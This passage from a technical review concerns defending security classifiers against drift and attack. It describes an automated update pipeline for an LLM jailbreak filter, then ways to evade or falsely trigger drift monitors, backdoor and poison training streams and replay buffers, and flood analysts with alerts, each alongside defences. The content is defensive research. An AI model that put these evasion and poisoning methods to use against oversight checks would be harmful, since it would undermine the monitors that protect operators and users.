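They object that triggers that fire on unfamiliar input, like AdaptiveGuard's, miss harmful content in ordinary wording. A request written in mathematical symbols looks strange, but a false claim about how to avoid injury can read like any other health advice. They gave AdaptiveGuard six new threats from Sangfor's traffic. Its trigger never fired on two of them, misinformation about physical harm and about territorial sovereignty, so the filter never learned them. It did fire on gambling requests, which also use ordinary language, so the objection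 applies only to some new topics.

The Sangfor system handles new jailbreak techniques and new harmful topics differently. Staff collect the techniques from customers, internal attack exercises, research papers and online forums, because Ming and colleagues consider automatic detection of them unreliable. For new topics, the system also computes a novelty score, the average distance between a conversation's embedding x and the ten nearest embeddings x′ in the training data:

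$$s(x)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{x'\in \text{10 nearest}}\left(1-\cos(x,x')\right)$$

The embeddings represent meaning, so a conversation can get a high novelty score even if its wording is ordinary. The system keeps conversations that score above the 99th percentile of training-data scores and groups similar ones. When a group reaches 30 conversations, security staff decide whether it is a new kind of harm, a harmless change or noise. Ming and colleagues say new topics were found mainly through customers, and they don't report how many the novelty score found first.

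Once staff confirm a threat and provide at least 30 examples, the system proceeds largely on its own:

1. Language models write about 4,000 training examples. For a new jailbreak technique, they rewrite stored harmful and harmless requests in the new style. For a new topic, they write harmful requests and harmless ones on the same subject, such as advice against gambling, so that the filter can't simply block the topic.
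2. Other checks remove badly formed or mislabelled examples. The current filter then classifies each remaining example eight times. The system keeps every example that the filter gets wrong or is unsure about, and a smaller share of the easy ones.
3. The system trains a new filter from the base model on the examples kept from all rounds.
4. The new version can go into service if its F1 on the new threat is at least 95% and its F1 on no earlier threat has fallen by more than five points. If it falls short, the system trains it further or generates new data. After a second failure, staff take over.

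Sangfor's filter has 1.7 billion parameters. The table compares its F1 before the six updates and after all of them with that of AdaptiveGuard.

| New threat | Sangfor, before | AdaptiveGuard | Sangfor, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7% | 93.6% | 96.2% |
| Role-play | 84.1% | 94.5% | 97.9% |
| Mathematical symbols | 58.0% | 92.5% | 97.0% |
| Gambling | 52.4% | 86.4% | 98.2% |
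| Physical-harm misinformation | 61.0% | 70.1% | 99.2% |
| Territorial misinformation | 21.6% | 18.8% | 99.1% |

The comparison is uneven because AdaptiveGuard uses a much smaller model, although Ming and colleagues let it train on their full set of generated examples whenever its trigger fired. The final Sangfor filter also scored 92–97% on three sets of jailbreaks built from published attack methods, and its results on general safety tests stayed about the same. These results make it less likely that the filter only learned the peculiarities of Sangfor's own traffic.

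Each update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. Between April and June 2026, the system closed 14 of 15 new threat scenarios without staff taking over. It failed on attacks in a language with little training data, because the models that write the examples were weak in that language. The 15 scenarios include only threats that someone had noticed, so they don't show how many others got past the filter.

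## Can attackers hide from the drift monitor or set it off?

Once an operator relies on a drift monitor, attackers have a reason to deceive it as well as the classifier. Some want to hide a real change so that a new attack keeps working for longer. Others want to cause alarms, to waste analysts' time or make engineers retrain the classifier on misleading data. The evidence on both comes from proofs and simulated attacks, so it shows what attackers could do but not how often they do it.

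### Changes that cancel out within a window

Most monitors compare the overall contents of two windows. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, prove that this leaves a gap whatever distance measure the monitor uses. Suppose a stream mixes two kinds of traffic, and f(t) is the share of one kind at time t. The monitor misses every change in f for which

$$\frac{1}{|W_1|}\int_{W_1} f(t)\,dt = \frac{1}{|W_2|}\int_{W_2} f(t)\,dt$$

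in each pair of windows W₁ and W₂ that it compares. Both windows then have the same distribution, so KL divergence, PSI and MMD are all zero apart from sampling noise. The table shows which changes satisfy this condition when the monitor updates continuously.

| Windows compared | Changes the monitor misses |
|---|---|
| Two neighbouring moving windows of length l | Any pattern that repeats every l |
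| A fixed reference and a moving window of length l | Any pattern that repeats every l after the reference period, with the same average as the reference |
| A growing reference and a moving window | Changes within the initial reference period, if the share then stays at that period's average |

For example, suppose known phishing messages make up 1% of email throughout the reference week. Later they all arrive within one hour a day and make up 24% of that hour's email. If total traffic is even, every 24-hour window still contains 1% phishing, so comparing it with the reference shows no change. A one-hour window would show the increase immediately.

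Hinder and colleagues tested the theory on simulated streams of 1,000 inputs, using MMD and a moving window of 100. With a fixed reference of 100 inputs, the smallest p-value for a repeating pattern was above 0.28 in about 90% of 500 runs, so no reasonable threshold would have raised an alarm in those runs. With a reference of 150 inputs, the p-value was 0.00 in at least 90% of runs, probably because the longer reference ended partway through the pattern and so had a different average.

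The undetected streams were suspiciously steady. Even without drift, at least one of many p-values would usually fall well below 0.28 by chance. The repeating pattern removes much of this chance variation by keeping the number of each kind of input nearly constant across windows. A long run without low p-values could therefore be a warning sign, although the experiments didn't test this.

An operator can also use the gap to ignore expected cycles. In pressure data from a water network, one-day windows flagged weekends, while one-week windows mainly flagged a leak.

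The theorem is of limited help to attackers. If the reference contains none of a new attack, the attack's average share there is zero, so any later use of the attack raises that average. To stay hidden from a monitor with a clean fixed reference, the attacker has to keep the increase too small to distinguish from noise.

### Changes too small to detect quickly

Under Lorden's bound, detection delay grows with the logarithm of the average run length γ, but the bound assumes that the size of the shift doesn't depend on γ. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026) prove in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* that an attacker who knows γ can make CUSUM's delay grow in proportion to γ, by making the shift smaller as γ grows so that γ × KL(before‖after) stays bounded.

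The smaller change also limits the damage. For the jailbreak filter that normally flags 0.5% of prompts, with γ at one million, the flagged share can rise only to about 0.51% if the product is 1. The delay is then about 460,000 prompts, roughly 140 times the 3,300 for a rise to 1%. But only about 46 extra flagged prompts arrive before the alarm, compared with about 17 for the larger rise.

### Altered malware and the score histogram

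Attackers may also try to change a malware file enough to fool the classifier without making its score look unusual for malware. Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, measured this trade-off on BODMAS. The simulated attacker has full access to a neural network and can change each feature by up to a set limit. One version of the attack adds a KL penalty meant to keep the altered features close to the originals. The success rate is the share of altered malware that the network classifies as benign, and PSI compares the altered malware's scores with the original malware's scores.

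| Limit, in standard deviations | Success, no penalty | PSI | Success, KL penalty | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 3.1% | 0.103 | 2.9% | 0.087 |
| 0.02 | 5.2% | 0.175 | 4.5% | 0.138 |
| 0.05 | 22.4% | 0.328 | 17.7% | 0.245 |
| 0.1 | 72.0% | 0.511 | 52.7% | 0.378 |

Nearly all of the 3% in the first row is probably malware the network would have missed anyway. From there, success and PSI rise together. The penalty lowers both but seems to improve the trade-off. At a PSI of 0.378, it gives 53% success, compared with roughly 36% when interpolating between the rows without a penalty. The penalty isn't a true KL divergence, because that compares shares, which can't be negative as standardised features can.

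An operator couldn't calculate these PSI values, because nobody knows in advance which files are malware. Suppose 1% of files are malware, and there are two score bins, with all the malware normally in the higher bin and all the benign files in the lower one. If 72% of the malware moves to the lower bin, the PSI for all traffic is only 0.009, far below the usual cut-offs. A significance test would still detect the change easily in a window of 5,000 files, because the higher bin would hold about 14 files instead of 50.

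In their attack, Acharya and Zhang changed the feature values directly, without producing working files, and some of those changes may be impossible in real malware.

### Deceiving the classifier and a per-sample detector

In the more realistic threat model of Yang, Lie and Papernot, analysts inspect the 500 most drifted files in a month and block any malware among them, so an altered malware file has to evade the classifier and stay out of the top 500. The test month had 6,212 files in BODMAS and 4,103 in the Android data, so analysts inspected 8% and 12% of them, respectively.

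The simulated attacker knows 10% of the defender's training files and builds substitute models from them. To keep the malware working, the attacker can only increase feature values, and on BODMAS can change only 17 of 2,381 features. At the smallest limit on changes, 78–79% of the altered BODMAS malware still got past the classifier on its own, and at the largest limit, 96–100% did.

Attackers who must evade both the classifier and CADE could succeed less often as already large changes grow larger. CADE flags files that lie at an unusual distance from the centre of each class, and large changes create combinations of features that were absent from its autoencoder's training data. Suppose its compressed representation were a single line, with the benign centre at 0, the malware centre at 8 and the class boundary at 4. Benign files have a median distance of 1 from their centre, with a MAD of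 0.2. A change that moves a malware file to position 1 makes it look like an ordinary benign file. A larger change that moves it to −3 still gets it past the classifier but gives it a CADE score of 10, which would probably put it on the analysts' list.

Transcendent would rank the same file among the least drifted, because it measures distance from a boundary instead of a centre. At −3, the file is farther from the boundary than ordinary benign files, so Transcendent treats it as a very typical benign file. Large changes that worked badly against CADE could therefore work well against Transcendent. On BODMAS, the attacks worked even better when Transcendent used the malware classifier's internal features, because that classifier's training doesn't force benign files and malware far apart the way CADE's training does.

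These results don't show that CADE is safe, because each simulated attack used only one substitute model, a copy of either the classifier or CADE's autoencoder. An attacker who used both might find changes that evade the classifier without overshooting the benign centre.

Yang, Lie and Papernot also simulated a backdoor. The attacker gets benign files with a chosen pattern into the next training set, so that the updated classifier passes malware with the same pattern. Analysts label the planted files correctly, since they are benign. On BODMAS, 100 planted files were enough for 87–100% of the malware with the pattern to pass the classifier when there was no drift detector. With the detector, planting more files sometimes lowered the success rate.

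Their explanation is that the autoencoder has to reconstruct every training file, so it must keep the planted files distinguishable from one another. If there isn't enough room near the benign centre, training moves files with the pattern farther out. In one version of the attack, with an autoencoder that compresses each file to eight numbers, the average distance from the centre of files with the pattern rose from 1.15 to 2.33 as the number of planted files increased from 100 to 1,000. With 128 numbers per file, the distance fell slightly on BODMAS but rose on the Android data, so the crowding depends on the data as well as the size of the autoencoder. Operators can't rely on crowding for protection, because an attacker can plant fewer files.

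### False drift that misleads retraining

Setting off the alarm can be much easier than avoiding it. In the earlier decision rule, the team sets its alarm at a weekly KL divergence of 0.01 over 10,000 apps. If one score bin normally holds 1% of the apps, about 175 extra harmless apps in that bin are enough to raise the alarm. The analysts would then spend a week on an audit that shows the classifier still works.

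Attacks on the drift monitor do more harm if an alarm triggers retraining automatically. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) uses the term adversarial drift for false data that imitates or distorts a real change. This data can make a classifier adapt to a change that never happened, slow its adaptation to a real one, or use up the labelling budget on planted examples. The planted data may be isolated corrupted examples or larger groups that form a consistent false pattern. The groups are more dangerous because outlier filters don't remove them.

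Their robust detector is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct each example and its label. It signals drift when the trend in its reconstruction error changes from one batch to the next. During training, one protection limits the influence of extreme examples. Another models the noise in each feature and switches off inputs that appear corrupted.

Korycki and Krawczyk compared it with five standard detectors on 12 data streams. They either randomly mislabeled 5–25% of examples or inserted 10–100 false groups of 250 examples each. The table gives the detectors' robustness scores for two streams of network attacks.

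| Stream | Wrong labels, standard detectors | Wrong labels, robust detector | False groups, standard detectors | False groups, robust detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDD intrusion data | 0.60–0.69 | 0.83 | 0.35–0.47 | 0.76 |
| Botnet traffic from connected devices | 0.73–0.87 | 0.95 | 0.63–0.74 | 0.90 |

The robust detector had the highest score on all 12 streams under both attacks. This ranking is more reliable than the size of the lead, which is harder to interpret because Korycki and Krawczyk define the score as a relative loss of performance but treat higher values as better.

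The protections matter more than the choice of network. Under false groups, the average score on the KDD data across tests with full and limited labels was 0.26 with neither protection, 0.53 with only the limit on extreme examples, 0.62 with only the noise model, and 0.72 with both.

These attacks are still much simpler than those a capable attacker might use. Random wrong labels resemble ordinary labelling errors, and the false groups came from standard data generators. The protections could also suppress real warnings. A new malware family may first appear as a few hundred similar files, much like a false group of 250 examples, and a detector that discounts such groups could discount the family too. Overall accuracy, which the experiments measured, would barely fall if this happened.

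### Flooding the analysts

Attackers can also try to exhaust the people who read the alarms. *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) models an attacker who hides a few real attacks among many feints, which trigger alerts but do no harm themselves. In the model, each new alert interrupts the analyst, who needs enough time on an alert to judge it correctly. Software can reduce the interruptions by highlighting only some alerts and dismissing the rest.

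Suppose an inspection takes ten minutes and alerts arrive at random, five minutes apart on average. An analyst who switches to every new alert can finish inspecting only 14% of them. If the software highlights every third alert and the analyst ignores the rest, the analyst can finish 68% of the highlighted alerts, or 23% of all alerts. Highlighting every fourth alert raises the share of highlighted alerts finished to 86% but lowers the share of all alerts finished to 21%. Huang and Zhu likewise found that an intermediate level of deliberate inattention gave the lowest risk.

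This benefit depends on every highlighted alert interrupting the analyst. An analyst who finished each ten-minute inspection before opening another alert could inspect half of the alerts. The results come from a numerical model, so they don't show how real analysts would behave under such an attack.

*RADAMS* (2021) uses reinforcement learning to choose which categories of alert to make less noticeable. That could help when feints and real attacks fall into different categories, but an attacker would try to put them in the same one. Grouping similar alerts into one case would be simpler, since many copies of the same feint would then need only one inspection.

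### Which defences help?

Keeping part of the monitor hidden can help against attackers who learn about a system by sending it test inputs. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, compared a hidden monitor with one that counts inputs near the classifier's decision boundary. Their simulated attacker avoided that region, and the boundary monitor missed the attack on all four datasets.

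The hidden monitor splits the features between two models. One classifies inputs, and the other runs in the background, where its outputs are kept secret. An attacker can learn which features affect the visible model but not which affect the hidden one, so a successful attack tends to make the two disagree. A rise in disagreement triggered an alarm on all four datasets, and updating the models required labels for only 2.5–5% of inputs. On phishing website data, accuracy over the whole stream was 90–91%, compared with 68.5% for the boundary monitor and 93.8% for a system that used every label.

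The test favoured the hidden monitor because half of all inputs were malicious and legitimate inputs never drifted. It therefore doesn't show how often ordinary software changes would cause false alarms. An attacker could also keep the two models in agreement by copying all of a benign file's features, including those whose importance is unknown.

Varying the window length removes most of the gap that Hinder and colleagues identified, because a pattern that cancels out in one window usually doesn't in another. But a daily pattern also repeats every 48 hours, so windows of 24 and 48 hours can both miss it. Windows of 24 and 31 hours together miss only patterns that repeat every hour. Choosing lengths at random would make it harder to fit an attack to them, though the experiments didn't test this. Monitors that look for any change inside a single window avoid the gap altogether.

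Using several different kinds of monitor makes hiding harder, since an attack has to evade all of them. CADE and Transcendent complement each other because a file far beyond the benign centre can score as unusual on one and typical on the other. But if any one monitor can raise an alarm, adding monitors also makes false alarms easier to cause. Requiring two out of three to agree reduces false alarms, though it also lets an attacker stay hidden by evading only two. A sensible compromise is to let any monitor trigger a small random audit, and to retrain only if the audit finds a decline. Making files look typical doesn't keep them out of a random sample, although a small sample will often miss a rare attack.

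Keeping a fixed reference beside a moving one guards against slow changes, but an attacker could still corrupt the reference data. The earlier decision rule adds a second reference window when an alarm proves harmless, so an attacker could send unusual but harmless files until the team accepts them as normal, then send malware that gets similar scores. Repeating this could shift the definition of normal step by step, much as gradual poisoning shifts the classifier. Analysts should therefore check where new traffic comes from before adding it to a reference, and keep the original reference for comparison.

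## What happens when attackers poison the updates or the replay buffer?

A classifier's training data is a more valuable target than a monitor's reference window, because errors in it can persist through many later versions of the model. Poisoning means placing data in the training stream or the replay buffer so that a later version makes errors. The harm depends mostly on what the attacker can access. Anyone can send inputs to a public service, which may then learn from them. Some attackers can also affect the labels, for example by fooling the antivirus engines that supply them. An attacker who has broken into the operator's systems may be able to change the replay buffer directly.

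### Gradual poisoning

Consider an intrusion detector that learns only from normal web traffic. It averages n stored requests to find their centre c, and flags a new request x if

$$\lVert x-c\rVert > r$$

The detector adds every request it accepts to the average that defines the centre of normal traffic, so the centre follows ordinary changes. Like self-training, this relies on the detector's own classifications. An attacker can send requests that the detector accepts but that lie to one side of the centre. Each one moves the centre slightly, and eventually the region that counts as normal includes an attack the detector would once have flagged.

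Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how far this can go. Their attacker knows the detector and its data at all times and can send new requests, but can't alter stored ones. Let D be the distance the centre has moved towards the attack, measured in radii r, after i poisoned requests. If the detector keeps all past data, starting with n requests, then

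$$D \le \ln\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right)$$

If the detector keeps only n requests and discards an old one for each new one, the centre's displacement D, measured in radii, can reach i/n after i poisoned requests. With n = 1,000, moving the centre by three radii takes 3,000 poisoned requests, compared with about 19,000 if the detector keeps every request.

Real attacks needed much smaller shifts. Kloft and Laskov compared 20 kinds of web exploit with normal requests recorded at a German research institute. The exploits typically lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary. At 0.18 radii, a detector that keeps all its data resists about 197 poisoned requests, and one with a fixed window resists 180. Keeping all the data therefore adds little protection here, and it slows the detector's response to real drift. Discarding the stored request most similar to the new one, which should preserve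 variety, didn't stop the attack either.

### Limits on traffic share and false positives

These figures assume that the attacker sends all the traffic. Normally, legitimate requests arrive too and pull the centre back. Let ν be the attacker's share of requests. A poisoned request pushes the centre by at most 1/n radii, and a legitimate one pulls it back by D/n on average. The two effects balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, so the expected displacement can't exceed

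$$D_{\max}=\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

however long the attack lasts. An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the centre by 0.053 radii, not quite enough for the nearest of the 20 exploits. By this formula, the exploits required between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. For one of the farthest, with a predicted requirement of 15.2%, a simulated attack succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%.

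How hard it is to reach such a share depends on how much traffic the service gets. An attacker would have to send about 176,000 poisoned requests a day to make up 15% of the traffic at a site with a million legitimate requests, but only about 35 at an internal server with 200. Separate models for each server or file type help operators notice small attacks, but they also make a large share easier to reach.

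The limit also depends on the detector learning from the legitimate requests. As the centre moves, some of them fall outside the boundary, and if the detector rejects them they no longer pull it back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a cap α on the false positive rate. When the detector flags more than this share of legitimate requests, it stops learning and returns to a safe earlier state. The expected displacement is then at most

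$$\frac{\nu+\alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}$$

For an attacker with 10% of the traffic, this gives 0.117 radii with a cap of 0.5%, close to the 0.111 from the simpler formula. A cap of 10% gives 0.235 radii, which is enough for all 20 exploits.

Operators have to measure the false positive rate before the detector learns from new data. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding the data back for a period such as 24 hours, which delays adaptation. Someone must also establish which requests are legitimate, because the detector's output alone doesn't show which alarms are false. An attacker who can push the rate above the cap can also stop the detector from learning, much as false drift can trigger unnecessary retraining.

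A model that gives less and less weight to new data may resist late poisoning but preserve the damage from early poisoning. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, studied linear classifiers that learn from one example at a time, with an attacker who knows the whole stream and can change a limited number of examples. The damage depended on where in the stream the changes fell. Classifiers whose learning rate dropped quickly were more vulnerable, probably because early examples then have the most influence and later clean ones can't correct them.

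### Mixed results in industrial control

For neural networks, the evidence on gradual poisoning comes from experiments, and two papers from the same research group disagree. Both used data from SWaT, a small water treatment plant built for security research. The detector was an autoencoder that reconstructed sensor readings and raised an alarm when the reconstruction differed too much from them. It retrained regularly on recent data that had raised no alarm. The simulated attacker controlled one sensor, knew everything about the detector, and tried to make it accept a false reading, such as a low water level in a tank that was about to overflow.

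Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, found the detector hard to poison. Of ten attacks in the data, six failed completely. The other four worked only after the researchers made the false readings less extreme. Adding two related sensors to the model stopped three of these. The fourth needed no poisoning because its reduced version was already below the alarm threshold. It failed when they lowered the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1.

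Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, got a less reassuring result on seven of the attacks on the plant. One of their two poisoning methods succeeded for all seven when the detector examined two consecutive readings at a time, and still succeeded for six when it examined 10 to 30.

The size of the attacks may explain much of the difference. In the earlier experiments, most false readings were far outside the normal range, with one sensor reaching 1.8 on a scale where its normal maximum was 1. The later experiments simulated attacks by altering normal data by up to the full normal range. It is probably easier to mislead a detector into accepting a familiar value at the wrong time than a value it has never seen.

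Kravchik and colleagues tested three defences:

- **A lower alarm threshold.** This made some attacks fail and others need more poisoned data. On the plant's data, the threshold could fall to 0.05 without causing false alarms.
- **Longer sequences of readings.** With 30 readings instead of two, one attack needed 32 poisoned samples instead of one. The F1 for ordinary attack detection fell from 0.846 with single readings to between 0.824 and 0.831 with longer sequences.
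- **Two detectors with different sequence lengths.** On synthetic signals, an attack that needed eight poisoned samples against one detector and five against the other needed 62 against both.

The two detectors together still accepted the attack eventually, so pairing them only delayed it. The delay is useful in a plant because ordinary process changes can undo slow poisoning and operators have more time to notice it.

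### Mislabelled malware in the training feed

Malware detectors usually learn from labelled files, so an attacker also has to get past the labelling process. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) simulates a vendor that automatically collects files, labels them and retrains a LightGBM detector. The attacker doesn't know the vendor's model or private data, but can build a substitute from public data that uses similar features. The attacker then submits working malware altered to look more like benign software.

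The table shows the detector's results on separate test files when the vendor labels the submitted malware as benign. The first column gives the percentage of poisoned samples.

| Training data | Malware caught | Benign files flagged | AUC | Alert threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 94.7% | 3.2% | 0.9922 | 0.60 |
| 2.85% lightly altered malware | 86.0% | 0.9% | 0.9918 | 0.79 |
| 6.73% heavily altered malware | 93.1% | 2.0% | 0.9922 | 0.70 |

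The smaller dose did more harm, raising the share of missed malware from 5.3% to 14.0%. Yet the AUC hardly changed, so the detector still ranked malware above benign files almost as well as before. The threshold did change, and the share of benign files flagged fell by more than two thirds. Much of the increase in missed malware may therefore come from the threshold rather than from what the model learned.

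Calibration is a plausible explanation. Dolejš and colleagues set thresholds with a target false positive rate of 0.5%. If malware labelled as benign is among the calibration files and gets high scores, it counts as a false positive and raises the threshold. Lightly altered malware probably keeps higher scores than heavily altered malware, so it would raise the threshold more. Dolejš and colleagues suggest instead that lightly altered files lie closer to the model's decision boundary. Resetting the threshold on trusted benign files would help distinguish the two explanations, and as a repair it would take much less work than retraining.

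The alterations may have mattered little. In the lightly altered set, only 2.9% of files changed from malicious to benign in the attacker's substitute model, while about 30% had already passed as benign. The detector's performance stayed stable when the vendor labelled the altered malware correctly. Ordinary labelling mistakes on unaltered malware might do similar damage, so early antivirus verdicts are a weak point even without a deliberate attack.

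Dolejš and colleagues also tested a filter that screens files before they enter the training set. Three models examine a file's byte statistics, its text and libraries, and its structure, respectively, and the filter admits the file only when all three agree. It stopped 95.6% of the most heavily altered samples, and the structural model alone stopped 94.2%. But the 95.6% figure doesn't cover the lightly altered samples, which did the most harm in the experiment.

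The filter kept 84.5% of clean data. At that rate, it would hold back 1,550 of 10,000 clean files a day, and a team that can review 80 files a day would need more than 19 days to check them. Discarding the files would avoid this work but would be risky, because the three models probably disagree most often about unfamiliar software, which the detector most needs to learn from.

### Poisoned replay buffers

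Tampering with a replay buffer once can affect many updates because the classifier trains on the stored examples repeatedly. Ariffin and colleagues used a buffer that kept a network intrusion detector above 99% accuracy on clean data. They also tested two attacks by someone who can change the stored examples but has no access to the model's weights. In the first, the attacker gives every stored flow a random wrong label. In the second, the attacker adds a chosen pattern to the packet timing of some stored flows and labels them "benign", which creates a backdoor for attacks that carry the same pattern.

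The percentages in the first column of the table give the buffer's size as a share of each class's training flows. In the attack on labels, "1%" therefore means that all the labels in a buffer of that size are wrong, not that 1% of labels are wrong.

| Buffer | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No replay | 0.52% | 0.001 |
| Clean replay | 99.95% | 0.996 |
| All labels wrong, 1% | 0.53% | 0.207 |
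| Backdoor, 1% | 99.92% | 0.968 |
| Backdoor, 5% | 99.82% | 0.905 |
| Backdoor, 10% | 97.76% | 0.893 |

When every label in the replay buffer was wrong, accuracy fell to about the level without replay. Ariffin and colleagues conclude that the model could no longer learn even the newest attacks, but its macro-F1 was 0.207, close to the 0.25 it would get from perfect scores on the last round's two attacks and zero on everything else. The model had probably learned those two attacks well and misclassified the older traffic because it had trained on the buffer's wrong labels.

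Even a basic accuracy test would catch this failure before release. The experiment doesn't show what happens when 1% or 10% of the stored labels are wrong, which would be harder to notice. A KL monitor on the buffer's features wouldn't reveal wrong labels. *Amnesia* (Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani, 2026) shows on image benchmarks that a buffer can pass a KL audit of its label mix and still be misused.

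The backdoor is harder to detect. Ariffin and colleagues report that 95–100% of attack flows with the timing pattern passed as benign in six of nine tests, while overall accuracy stayed above 97%. The other three tests gave impossible success rates of 150%, 199% and 220%. The researchers estimated each rate by subtracting a clean model's errors from the poisoned model's errors and dividing by the number of flows that received the pattern in that round. One of the impossible results involved only 20 such flows, so ordinary differences between the two models could distort it. In the other two, the test set still contained flows altered in an earlier round. The six plausible figures use the same estimate, so a direct count of the flows that passed would be stronger evidence.

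The backdoor is easier to detect at some buffer sizes than at others. With a 10% buffer, the error rate rose from 0.05% to 2.24%, about 45 times as high, which a careful release test would flag. With a 1% buffer, it rose only to 0.08%. Macro-F1 also fell, but part of that drop could be chance because the test set had only two Heartbleed flows.

### Updating doesn't stop evasion

Even when its updates aren't poisoned, a detector may be open to attackers who alter their malware to evade it. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained a program to alter malicious Android apps without breaking them, and used it against seven detectors over three years of apps. Some detectors received labels each month for the 400 apps they were least certain about. Others went through adversarial training, which adds successfully altered malware, correctly labeled, to the training data.

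In the table, performance over time is the area under time for F1, as a percentage. An attacker with full access can see the detector's features and scores, while an attacker without full access can see only its verdicts.

| Training | Performance over time | Evasion, full access | Evasion, verdicts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Active learning | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
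| Adversarial training, no updates | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training, then active learning | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Altered malware in every update | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Active learning nearly doubled performance over time but barely reduced evasion. Ordinary updates made an adversarially trained detector easier to evade again, which resembles catastrophic forgetting. Including altered malware in every update preserved both the performance gain and the resistance to evasion, so a replay buffer should probably hold such examples alongside ordinary malware.

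The very low evasion rates apply to attackers who learned their methods at the start and never adapted to the updated detector. In a separate test, McFadden and colleagues hardened detectors against an attacker who could use half of the available kinds of alteration. That attacker evaded them 8.7% of the time, but the rate rose to 91.3% when all the alterations were available. Adversarial training also reduced ordinary detection at first, with average F1 falling from 80.4% to 74.8% in the first month.

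### Defences and their costs

Official guidance on defending against poisoning is written for AI systems in general, so a security team still has to work out how much each recommended measure would help its own detector. The US standards institute NIST published a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in March 2025. It separates poisoning that lowers overall performance from targeted poisoning and backdoors, and its countermeasures include cleaning the training data and using more robust training methods. *AI Data Security*, published in May 2025 by the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies, covers risks from the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and drift. It recommends tracking where data comes from, checking its integrity with cryptographic hashes and digital signatures, and monitoring a system's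 inputs and outputs for drift.

Provenance records, which show where each training example came from, let operators limit how much any one source contributes, as Kloft and Laskov's bound requires, and remove a source's examples if it later proves hostile. The limit works only if sources are hard to fake. An attacker with four accounts, each capped at 5%, controls 20% of the data. That allows a shift of 0.25 radii, more than any of the 20 web exploits needed. Strict caps also discard useful data, because a single customer may be the first to receive a new malware campaign.

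Integrity checks protect examples after analysts have approved them. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. The software can compute a hash for each example and its label, keep a signed list of the hashes on a separate system, and check the stored examples against that list before every update. A typical hash takes 32 bytes, so a buffer of 1,000 examples needs only 32 kilobytes of hashes. This check would expose both of the attacks that Ariffin and colleagues simulated if the attacker had changed only the stored copies. They recommend integrity protection but didn't test it. If the attacker controls the labelling process, the hashes will be computed from false labels and the check will pass.

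Analysts can look for false labels by checking a random sample of the buffer. If 50 of 1,000 stored labels are wrong, a sample of 60 has about a 96% chance of including at least one. If only 10 are wrong, the chance is 46%. A team that can review 80 labels a day would need about two and a half weeks to check the whole buffer, so a full check makes more sense after an incident than before every update.

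A trusted test set contains examples that have carefully checked labels and are never used in training. It would easily catch the damage in the ingestion experiment, since the clean detector would miss about 53 of 1,000 malicious test files and the poisoned one about 140. Comparing the two versions at the same false positive rate would also show whether the threshold or the ranking caused the extra misses. The set needs regular additions as software and attacks change, and each addition takes analysts' time and gives an attacker another chance to insert bad data. The set can't reveal a backdoor unless some of its examples contain the pattern that triggers it.

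Delaying the use of new data gives antivirus vendors time to correct early verdicts and analysts time to notice a suspicious source. Engineers can also run a new version of the detector beside the old one before letting it block anything. Both delays leave users with an older detector while new malware spreads. Security teams could shorten the delay for examples that analysts have checked by hand and keep the full delay for automatically labeled ones. Neither delay stops poisoning that is slow enough to look like ordinary drift.

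Rollback limits the damage when the other defences fail. Engineers need to save the buffer and the threshold along with the model, because restoring the model alone would let the next update replay the same poisoned examples. For a detector with one million weights and a buffer of 1,000 Android apps, weekly copies for a year take only about 240 MB. The bigger drawback is that a rollback also removes everything the detector has learned since that copy was saved, including genuine new attacks, so engineers have to add the clean examples again. If nobody knows when the poisoning began, engineers can test saved versions on an attack that should have been caught. If every version after a certain date misses it, a binary search finds the last good one among 52 in at most six tests.
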